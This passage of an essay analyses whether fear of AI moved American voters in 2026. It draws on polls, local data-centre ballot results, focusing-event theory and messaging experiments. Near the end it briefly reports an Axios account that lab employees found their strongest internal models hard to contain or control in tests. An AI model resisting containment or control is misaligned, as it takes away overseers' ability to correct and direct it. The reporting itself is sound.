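Most Americans already worry about AI, though few have seen it do serious harm. The argument's fifth premise is that this worry alone does not yet sway enough voters. The first large test of this premise was the November 2026 midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Voters in dozens of towns rejected data centres by wide margins, but hardly anyone told pollsters that AI had decided their choice of candidate.

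### What Americans think of AI

In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent answered "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

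About eight in ten respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This was the survey question closest to the fear of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. But few people would oppose human control, and respondents did not have to say what they would give up for it. About half of all respondents put a high priority on promoting innovation, so around three in ten or more must have rated both goals highly, even though a halt to AI development would sacrifice innovation for control.

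Republicans seem to take AI's risks less seriously than Democrats and independents do. In a September poll for The Economist, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In July, 63 per cent of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI and 14 per cent were more excited than concerned, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026).

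The average respondent also leaned towards regulating AI in all seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, including China, where people cannot vote the national government out.

Americans can vote their leaders out, but many do not know whom to trust on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Some also feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving lorries and mentioned the killer robots in the *Terminator* films, but said he could do nothing to control AI. Someone who feels this way may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without checking a candidate's position on it.

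### How pollsters measure salience

Pollsters can ask voters to rate each issue separately, pick the most important one, or choose between conflicting goals. AI looks much more important when voters rate issues separately than it does on the other two measures.

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in NBC News's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters could give every issue on the list that rating, and more of them gave it to government corruption (90 per cent), the cost of living (89), the war in Iran (74) and immigration enforcement (73). On average, voters called nearly four of these five issues crucial or major.

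Voters who have to pick a single issue rarely pick AI. In an NBC poll in October, 3 per cent said that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their votes. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said that AI came last with 1 per cent, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). In Emerson College Polling's July survey, 84 per cent of voters named threats to democracy, the economy, immigration or healthcare as their top issue, which left 16 per cent for everything else.

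| What pollsters asked voters | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How big a factor were AI and data centres in your vote? | NBC exit poll | 56% crucial or major |
| The same, for AI data centres | AP Voter Poll | About 25% crucial |
| How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote? | TrueDot, half the sample | 57% a lot or some |
| Did those positions influence your vote at all? If so, how much? | TrueDot, other half | 33% influenced |
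| Which issue was most important in your vote? | TrueDot | 3% data centres |
| What drove your vote? | Cygnal | 1% AI |

TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters five days before the election and randomly varied the wording of its question about data centres. The share who said data centres had influenced them was 24 points lower when people were first given the chance to say that data centres had not. Lundry attributes this to a tendency, when people are asked *how much* something mattered, to say it mattered at least a little. OpenAI paid for the survey and would prefer voters not to care about data centres, but NBC's October poll also produced a figure of 3 per cent.

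Even these low figures may overstate how many people vote out of fear of AI, because most of the questions were about data centres, either alone or together with AI. Someone who voted against a candidate because of electricity bills would count towards the 56 per cent.

An open question is a stricter test because people answer in their own words, without a list to remind them of AI. The 2016 survey in which almost nobody named automation as the country's main problem used an open question.

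Survey questions that make people choose between competing goals are closer to what voters face in an election. When TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritise in 2027, 10 per cent picked data centres, 38 per cent the economy and 27 per cent the cost of groceries. Lundgren and Tallberg had people choose between safety and innovation, but not between AI and other issues. A better test of how much AI matters to voters would ask them to choose between a candidate who promised to slow AI and one who promised cheaper food.

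The premise about fear therefore held in November 2026, at least for elections between candidates, but it may not hold for long. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that the 3 per cent who named data centres as their top issue are a small minority, but that nobody would have done so in 2024.

### Local votes on data centres

In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures for the whole year. On 3 November alone, voters decided 41, and opponents of data centres won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a results tracker that Lundry built, lists 47 measures, of which opponents won 46.

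Most of these victories were large, with opponents winning a median of about 77 per cent of the vote across the 47 contests. Roughly 260,000 votes were cast in total, an average of about 5,500 per contest. Ohio held 21 of the contests. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance and other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while Granville, Piqua and others approved outright bans, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

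The towns were not a random sample of the country. Many voted because opponents had already organised and collected signatures, and campaigns that collected too few do not appear in the results. In Joplin, Missouri, for example, opponents submitted about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. But the results closely match national opinion. In both the NBC and CBS exit polls, 76 per cent of voters opposed a data centre in their community.

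Small electorates also make it much easier to force a vote. Opponents in Wilmington, Ohio, needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning of land for a $6 billion data centre, while a proposed statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts needed 413,487. Neighbours fighting a particular building could organise more easily than a whole state, as Olson's theory would predict.

The more concrete the question, the more heavily people voted against data centres.

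| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halts, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on how towns approve large developments | 5 | 51% |

The rules in the last row did not mention data centres. The opponents lost only on one of these, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 per cent of 430 voters rejected requiring an independent review and public hearing for large industrial projects. The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, passed with 87 per cent of the vote and required the developer of a very large data centre to post a bond before receiving a tax break.

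### One issue or many

Because a ballot measure covers a single issue, someone who opposes a data centre can vote against it without compromising on anything else she cares about. To vote for a candidate who opposes it, she may have to accept that candidate's views on taxes, abortion and immigration. In the CBS exit poll, 62 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, but *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

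Suppose 77 of a town's 100 voters oppose a planned data centre. In a referendum, the voters reject it by 77 to 23. On the same day they elect a mayor, and only one of the two candidates opposes the data centre. For 96 voters, party loyalty, taxes and schools matter more, and they split evenly between the candidates. The other four have no preference on anything else, so they vote on the data centre, three against it and one for it. The candidate who opposes it wins by 51 votes to 49. When a pollster later asks what drove people's votes, 4 per cent name the data centre.

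In this example, an issue that hardly anyone votes on decides who becomes mayor, but only because the race is so close. Now suppose both candidates oppose the data centre. Voters can't use the issue to choose between them, so the pollster's figure falls to zero, even though the data centre's opponents are certain to get what they want. A low figure can therefore mean either that an issue has no political influence or that politicians have already given way on it.

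Some politicians do appear to have responded to public resistance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, noted that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo thought they were reacting to public resistance but had not seen either governor's private polling.

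### Candidates who campaigned on data centres

Some Democrats made data centres central to their campaigns and won. Sherrod Brown's advertisements called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and in August a memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly described data centres as an anchor around Husted's neck. Brown won by about five points. Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centres. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) suggests that the issue also contributed to a surprise Democratic victory in New Jersey's second congressional district.

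Across the country, however, Democrats whose advertising led with data centres tended to do worse than other Democrats, according to figures cited by *Reason*. Before the election, campaign staff from both parties told the *New York Post* that the message was performing poorly. *Reason* suggests that Democrats struggled to stand out because candidates of all kinds had turned against data centres. They may also have done worse because they used the message more in districts that were harder to win. Neither the successes nor the averages show how the same candidates would have done with different advertisements.

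The Democrats won by so much that the effect of any one issue is hard to isolate. Garofalo (2026), who works for a group that campaigns against corporate power, begins *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* with high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party, all of which pointed to a Democratic win. National Journal's *The problem with analyzing a tsunami election* (2026) warns that the results show that voters rejected Donald Trump and the Republicans, but not necessarily what else voters want. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) reports that the winning coalition was divided over which issues mattered most.

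Survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts go further in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), arguing that Republicans' connections with an unpopular industry may have lost them votes. But the survey they draw on dates from August and shows that people opposed data centres, not that anyone changed which party they supported because of them. CBS found that most opponents of data centres voted Democratic, but Democrats were also more likely to oppose data centres in the first place (87 per cent did).

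Democrats may have gained an advantage on data centres without gaining one on AI. Climate Power, an advocacy group, said a Hart Research exit poll showed Democrats with a 21-point lead on AI data centres among voters in closely fought areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue*, 2026). Six weeks before the election, the AP-NORC survey had found the parties almost level on AI in general. Climate Power has an interest in the result, and the two polls differed in their questions and respondents. But the gap would make sense if Democrats attacked data centres as part of a wider complaint about prices and corporate power. *blue? for november? groundbreaking!* (2026), from the progressive polling group Data for Progress, describes Democratic campaigns in those terms, with billionaires, large technology companies and data centre developers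 among their targets.

### What AI money bought

AI companies' supporters also spent heavily. When the political network Leading the Future started in August 2025, it said it had about $100 million in backing, according to Mills. Its backers include well-known technology investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

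A record of wins and losses is weak evidence of such a group's influence, though. A group can improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway, and one that backs both parties will have some allies in office whatever the result. It can also gain influence without changing voters' minds about AI, if its money makes legislators more willing to listen when they draft a bill. Wins are equally weak evidence for groups that fund candidates who favour AI safety rules. If AI drives 1 per cent of votes, their candidate may have won for unrelated reasons.

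The AI industry's spending could not stop the public from turning against data centres, which had become the subject of a national debate. Olson expected a single industry to have less influence in such debates than on issues that concern only that industry.

### The case that opposition is local

In TrueDot's survey, the worry about data centres that people named most often was higher electricity bills (23 per cent), followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid (15 per cent each) and water use (13 per cent). In a University of Houston poll, 76 per cent of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. According to Consumer Reports, about 80 per cent of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their bills had already gone up, and one American in five had cut back on groceries to pay their electricity bills.

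Lundry concludes that the 2026 election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of that issue people could see and vote against. Although people cannot vote directly on the price of eggs, they can vote against a data centre they think will raise their electricity bills.

When the University of Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment and 15 per cent their quality of life, including noise and the look of the buildings. Some of these concerns predate the current alarm about AI. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Black environmental organisers have fought data centres for years.

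The best evidence that location matters comes from a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters. Forty per cent supported data centres in the country as a whole and 40 per cent opposed them, but 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 per cent opposed them in their own town. A data centre can train the same AI system anywhere, so someone whose main fear was AI should object equally wherever it is built. On these figures, about 25 of the 65 points of local opposition depend on how close the data centre is.

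### The case that it stands for wider unease

That still leaves 40 per cent who opposed data centres anywhere in the country, and opposition has grown quickly. Fortune reported that in September 2025, 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. Among the voters Emerson surveyed, opposition rose from 42 per cent in December 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026. In the Annenberg survey, it rose from 49 to 61 per cent during 2026, according to PBS. Many of those who changed their minds probably had no data centre planned near them, but they may have read about other people's bills.

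Opposition also varies with education in a way that electricity bills do not easily explain. In Emerson's July survey, 79 per cent of people with postgraduate degrees opposed data centres, compared with 37 per cent of those with only a high school education. People with less education tend to earn less, so higher bills should strain them more and make them more likely to oppose data centres. Party loyalty may account for part of the difference, because graduates are more likely to be Democrats.

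In focus groups, Buchanan heard complaints that had little to do with power or water. Participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered if technology companies would use them to collect more personal information. When told that data centres also run services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some replied that those already worked well enough. Mamo found voters angrier about a feeling that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control than about anything specific AI had done. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, linked this to an older distrust of social media companies and to AI executives' own warnings about job losses.

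Many people were also angry about who makes the decisions. In TrueDot's survey, 28 per cent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23 per cent who cited the data centres. In Wilmington, the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by the summer, yet about 80 per cent of voters still rejected the council's four rezonings in November. They may have wanted to keep the next developer away, to rebuke the council, or both.

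The two accounts are compatible. A woman might first oppose a data centre because of her electricity bill, then find that opposing it lets her act on a distrust of AI companies she previously couldn't express. But the evidence for local motives is firmer, since it comes from what people said mattered to them and how their answers changed with distance from a data centre. The evidence for wider unease depends more on focus groups and inference from trends.

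### What opponents of data centres could bring to a coalition

If opposition is mainly about bills, noise and water, companies can resolve much of it by spending money. In Cygnal's *National Voter Briefing* (2026), 86 per cent of voters supported laws requiring AI data centres to pay for their own expansion of the power grid. Such a law would address the most common complaint and let AI development continue. A voluntary promise would be less effective, because only 25 per cent were confident that companies would keep their pledge to protect other customers from higher bills.

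A coalition built on local opposition would also face resistance from construction unions, whose members build data centres. PBS reports that union leaders say membership is growing faster than they have ever seen. When a town council debates a project, union members often come to the meeting to answer residents' complaints. Some unions that might have joined a campaign against AI over job losses elsewhere therefore have members who would lose work if the campaign succeeded.

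If opposition to data centres reflects a wider unease about AI, supporters of restraint have more public support to draw on. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. People whose vote does not depend on AI may still welcome tough treatment of the industry from whoever wins. But a crackdown could mean higher taxes or stricter privacy rules rather than restraint. Mamo, who had heard the unease at first hand, thought a national ban on building data centres would be a mistake because some places want the investment.

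Supporters of restraint might do better with a ballot measure on AI itself, which would let people vote on it separately from prices and party loyalty, as the local votes did for data centres. The United States has no national referendum, so supporters could try this only in states and towns, although the most advanced AI systems are a national and international concern. A limit on training more capable AI systems is also harder to picture than a building. Restrictions on a particular data centre won 79 per cent of the vote but rules about procedure won only 51 per cent, and voters may see a limit on training as more like a procedure.

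## How a technological risk gains public attention and keeps it

By November 2026 most Americans were uneasy about AI, but very few named it as the main issue behind their vote. Other dangers were in the same position for years before governments suddenly acted. Political scientists have found that worry alone rarely leads governments to act. Usually an event draws public attention to the danger, and somebody already has a proposal ready.

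### Events, remedies and openings

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls this a focusing event. His book *After Disaster* (1997) defines it as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The industry responsible therefore has no time to prepare its case before the public learns of the harm.

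Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that disasters of similar size could have very different political effects. After an earthquake, engineers and seismologists pressed Congress for safer buildings. No similar profession did this after hurricanes, so Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims.

John Kingdon explained why preparation matters so much in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. Kingdon found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Specialists may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power wants it. Then a disaster draws attention to the problem, or an election brings in politicians open to the idea, and this briefly opens a "policy window". Congress had been arguing over liability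 for oil spills since the mid-1970s when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. It could work from existing bills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Similarly, Congress passed a stalled bill on medicines after the drug thalidomide was found to cause birth defects.

Kingdon doubted that one event is usually enough to draw lasting attention. An event has more effect if it confirms what people already suspect, or if similar events follow. The public is already suspicious of AI, and an accident could confirm those suspicions.

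After the event, someone has to keep connecting it to the danger. In *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins combined 74 surveys to track Americans' concern from 2002 to 2010. Extreme weather had no effect on nationwide concern. Political leaders' positions and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also had an effect, but it mostly followed from those two. People who see a flood on the news apparently do not connect it with climate change unless someone they trust makes the connection.

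Opinion on AI may have begun to follow political leaders in the same way. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Bernie Sanders, a prominent left-wing senator, took up the subject during that period. But liberals may also have grown more worried because they distrust the AI companies, or the Republican administration that oversees them.

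### Why attention fades

Public interest tends to fade even when the problem remains. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts know about a problem before most people do. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which at first assumes the country can solve the problem quickly. People gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and news coverage shifts to a newer issue.

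Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it day to day, if its causes also brought large benefits to a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was no longer exciting to watch. AI closely fits the second condition. A woman who reads about an AI disaster may want AI development halted. A few months later, she may have heard that a halt would delay a treatment for her father's illness, and she has had no trouble with her own chatbot. In that case, AI's gains would weaken support for restraint by shortening public alarm rather than preventing it.

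Downs expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than concern about most other problems because people could see and smell pollution, it threatened nearly everyone, and they could blame a few rich companies. People can also blame rich companies for the risk of losing control of AI, but they can't see or smell that risk. Downs added that agencies and programmes founded while the public cares about a problem often keep working after public concern fades, as the US Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970, has done. A few months of attention could therefore be enough for supporters of restraint if they used that time to win a law with an agency to enforce it.

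### Five conditions for lasting attention

Taken together, these theories suggest that a harm is most likely to give AI lasting salience under five conditions:

1. People can identify the victims, by name or at least by group.
2. People clearly attribute the harm to AI.
3. Someone has a policy ready that would plausibly have prevented it.
4. An organised group campaigns for that policy.
5. Politicians, journalists or further incidents keep repeating the link between the harm and AI.

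Polls could test this list of conditions. If the list is right, an incident that met all five should raise the share of people who name AI, unprompted, as the country's most important problem, and that increase should last at least a year. After an incident that met only the conditions on victims and attribution, the increase should disappear within months. A lasting increase after an event with no clear culprit and no campaign about it would be evidence against the list.

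The condition about organisation was largely unmet in 2025. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, argued in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that a movement needs widely shared anger, and that anger about AI was still fragmented. The group's Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" in which polls showed majorities worried about AI, but there were no mass demonstrations and few people joined campaigns.

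### An experiment with political messages

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether politicians could close this gap by talking about AI. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. A control group of 3,304 people read no statement.

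All participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. In the control group, 64 per cent wanted intervention and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each message changed these figures, in percentage points.

| Message | Wanted intervention | Willing to sign a petition | Willing to sign, US only |
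|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −5.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude in their summary that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but their results support this only for the optimistic and balanced messages. The pessimistic message, which is closest to what a campaigner would use, made people want intervention but did not change their willingness to sign.

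Across the three countries, the balanced message mostly reduced willingness to campaign for AI, with support for the optimistic petition falling by 3.4 points. In the United States, however, support for the pessimistic petition fell by 4.4 points among people who read the balanced message and by 5.2 points among those who read the optimistic one. Americans who read about AI's gains thus became less willing to campaign against its harms, as the weak version of the argument about gains predicts. The researchers found no significant difference between countries, so the larger American effect may be partly chance.

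Almost 43 per cent of the sample said they were willing to sign a petition, but only about one in 14 of those people, or 3 per cent of the sample, signed one. The survey company would not let the researchers offer the link until the end of the questionnaire, which gave people time to lose interest. Among those who signed publicly, 52 per cent chose the balanced petition and 36 per cent the pessimistic one, so only about 1 per cent of all participants publicly signed a petition against AI's effects on workers. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to messages, so they cannot tell whether any message changed what people did.

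About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey, and the messages no longer had a detectable effect on the policies they wanted. The smaller sample could have missed a small effect, and an American election and the fall of the German government had drawn people's attention. But campaigners also have to compete with other news, so this is some evidence that a message needs repeating. Because the messages were about jobs, participants who wanted politicians to "intervene" may have wanted retraining or a higher minimum wage rather than restraint.

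### The case for talking about everyday harms

Many campaigners believe they should talk about harms people can picture. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach from psychology and tests 18 messages. People push away reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and remember best what relates to their own lives. These tendencies weaken a warning that AI will kill everyone, but not a warning about a teenager's chatbot.

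The test took place in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero through several famous warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot. His case had an identifiable victim and involved a specific product that people could blame.

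These rankings show which message people prefer, not whether they would act on it. In focus groups, people cared about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Social Change Lab then ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, which measured people's willingness to act after reading about a particular harm. On an index from 0 to 100, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, a far larger share than in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, though those in the trial had just spent time reading about AI's harms. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

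Everyday harms also draw in people who already have something at stake. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men. In the article, Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that the people AI hurts most will fight hardest. On this view, job losses, surveillance and data centres stem from the same problem that worries people who fear extinction, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives have too much power. A parent who comes to a meeting about chatbots may stay to hear why nobody can reliably control them.

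### The case for talking about extinction

Warnings of extinction call for restraint, however they test in focus groups. Companies can address other concerns without it. A company can make its chatbot safer for children or pay its neighbours' electricity bills and still train more capable systems. Only someone who believes that a more capable system could kill everyone has a strong reason to insist that nobody build it. Such a person may campaign even when her own contribution hardly matters, as Olson noted of utopians. The commentator Anton Leicht fears, however, that a popular movement would drop extinction altogether.

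People can take extinction seriously without thinking it likely. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, in which participants thought society should spend far more on preventing extinction. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, though participants thought the chance would have to be higher before prevention became the top priority. Spread over 75 years, 5 per cent is about 1 in 1,500 a year. In the earlier example of 100 people, a smaller risk, 1 in 10,000, was enough to cancel a winner's $1,000 gain. The 5 per cent covers all causes of extinction, not only AI, but it suggests that many people already hold beliefs that would justify giving up a good deal for safety.

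Experiments show that arguments about extinction can persuade people. In three experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction raised participants' rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

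Attending a live discussion may make people more concerned about AI risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk based on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. These results may not hold for the wider public, because the audience had chosen to come and its starting estimates were already far higher than those of most AI researchers. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and some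 people may have felt they ought to agree with a talk they had just enjoyed.

Critics have argued that such warnings distract people from present harms like biased software. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In one of their experiments, extinction headlines appeared to make people see present harms as less serious, but a larger follow-up experiment did not confirm this. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the result as an example of a general rule that one worry about AI seldom crowds out another.

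Participants in those experiments could worry about both kinds of harm, but a campaign has to choose which demand to lead with. The evidence is fairly consistent that everyday harms recruit more people, while the evidence for extinction warnings concerns beliefs, not action. Campaigners who want safety regulation therefore have little reason to lead with extinction. Those who want restraint may have to recruit people through everyday harms and then persuade them of a larger danger, but none of these studies followed people long enough to show whether that works. The public may not come to agree fully with the most alarmed campaigners in any case. A September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found, according to the title of its report, that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

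### Three possible focusing events in 2026

Several events in 2026 could have focused attention on AI. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft's email and office software, JPMorgan Chase's payments, Apple's online services and an internal network at the National Security Agency. A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights from taking off across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures, and that Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

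According to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, AI did play an indirect part in at least one failure. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Organisations rushed to repair them, and after the repairs some of the NSA's systems did not "come back up". The NSA said only that the network had gone down during routine maintenance. Even if Clayton is right, a voter could blame AI for exposing the flaws or credit it with finding them before criminals did. The obvious remedies, such as better testing of software updates, would not restrain AI.

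Americans noticed the outages. In YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026), a poll taken from 20 to 23 November, 65 per cent of Americans were worried about major cyberattacks, including 27 per cent who were very worried. Most Americans already thought AI was bad for society before the outages began, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), published in October. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, including one by Pew in which 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Because these polls asked different questions, they cannot show whether the outages changed anyone's view of AI.

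The second event had highly visible victims. A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the military choose targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude, but Amodei said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any part, and that a human makes the final decision. The remedy campaigners have most often prepared for military AI is a law requiring a human decision. If a human did make the final decision on this strike, such a law might not have prevented the deaths.

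American voters also had another explanation, the war itself. In NBC's exit poll, more of them called the war an important factor in their vote than said the same of AI and data centres. Concern about AI rose among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but too much else happened in those years to attribute any of the increase to the strike.

The third event was a warning without an accident. On 24 November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Nobody disputes that AI is the source of this danger, and the people giving the warning know the systems well. But they have no victims to point to, and they disagree on the remedy. Some think the problem can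 be fixed, some want training to stop, and some would keep the models for internal use. YouGov's poll on the outages closed the day before the report appeared, so it cannot measure the report's effect.

| | Identifiable victims | Blame on AI | Ready policy | Organised group | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November outages | Many people, briefly | Mostly denied | For cybersecurity | Weak | Too early to tell |
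| Minab strike | About 120 children, abroad | Disputed | For military AI | Weak | Overshadowed by the war |
| Employees' warnings | None so far | Clear | Disputed | Possible | Too early to tell |
| Local data centres | Neighbours | Clear for the building | Bans and ballot measures | Strong | Strong |

Data centres come closest to meeting all five conditions, and their opponents won nearly every local vote. They won without a disaster, which suggests that a steady grievance, such as a rising electricity bill, can substitute for a focusing event. But people who blamed a data centre for their grievances did not necessarily blame AI.

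### When the cause is in dispute

People would probably dispute the cause of a serious AI accident. For example, a bad decision by an AI system, an engineer who ignored an alarm, and a worn cable might together cause a power cut. The company that made the system would know the most about the system's role, but it would also have the strongest reason to blame the other causes.

Public attention may fade before a dispute over AI's role in an accident is settled. The Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab almost nine months after the war began. If public interest in an accident halved every two months, only a sixty-fourth of it would remain by the time a one-year inquiry blamed AI. Uncertainty might also discourage people from campaigning in the meantime. The Americans who read that AI could bring both gains and losses became less willing to sign a petition. People who hear that AI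 may or may not have caused a disaster might react similarly, though no experiment discussed here tested that.

A dispute over AI's role can also help campaigners, because each new document or hearing gives journalists a reason to return to the story and repeat the possible link. People who already distrust AI companies may not wait for the findings before blaming AI. Chernobyl left no doubt about which technology had failed, but mad cow disease made many Europeans warier of genetically modified food even though it had nothing to do with genetic modification. Support based on a mistaken cause is fragile, however. If a campaign blamed AI for a power cut and investigators then traced it to a worn cable, the company could use the mistake to discredit the next warning, even if that warning was correct.

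Before an accident happens, supporters of restraint could ask for rules that would make its cause easier to establish. A law could require companies to keep records of what their AI systems did and let an independent body examine them, as air accident investigators examine flight recorders. Although this would be safety regulation, companies that expected the records to clear them might support it. The law would also help investigators reach a finding sooner, while voters were still paying attention.

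## Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

If feeling a technology's benefits makes people resist restraining it, a technology whose benefits they hardly notice should be easier to restrain. Western countries have held back two such technologies, nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops. American electricity companies stopped ordering nuclear reactors in 1978 and did not start again for decades. The European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004. Europeans readily took medicines made by genetic modification during the same years, and comparing those medicines with GM crops is the closest available test of whether felt benefits protect a technology from restraint.

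### American reactors before 1979

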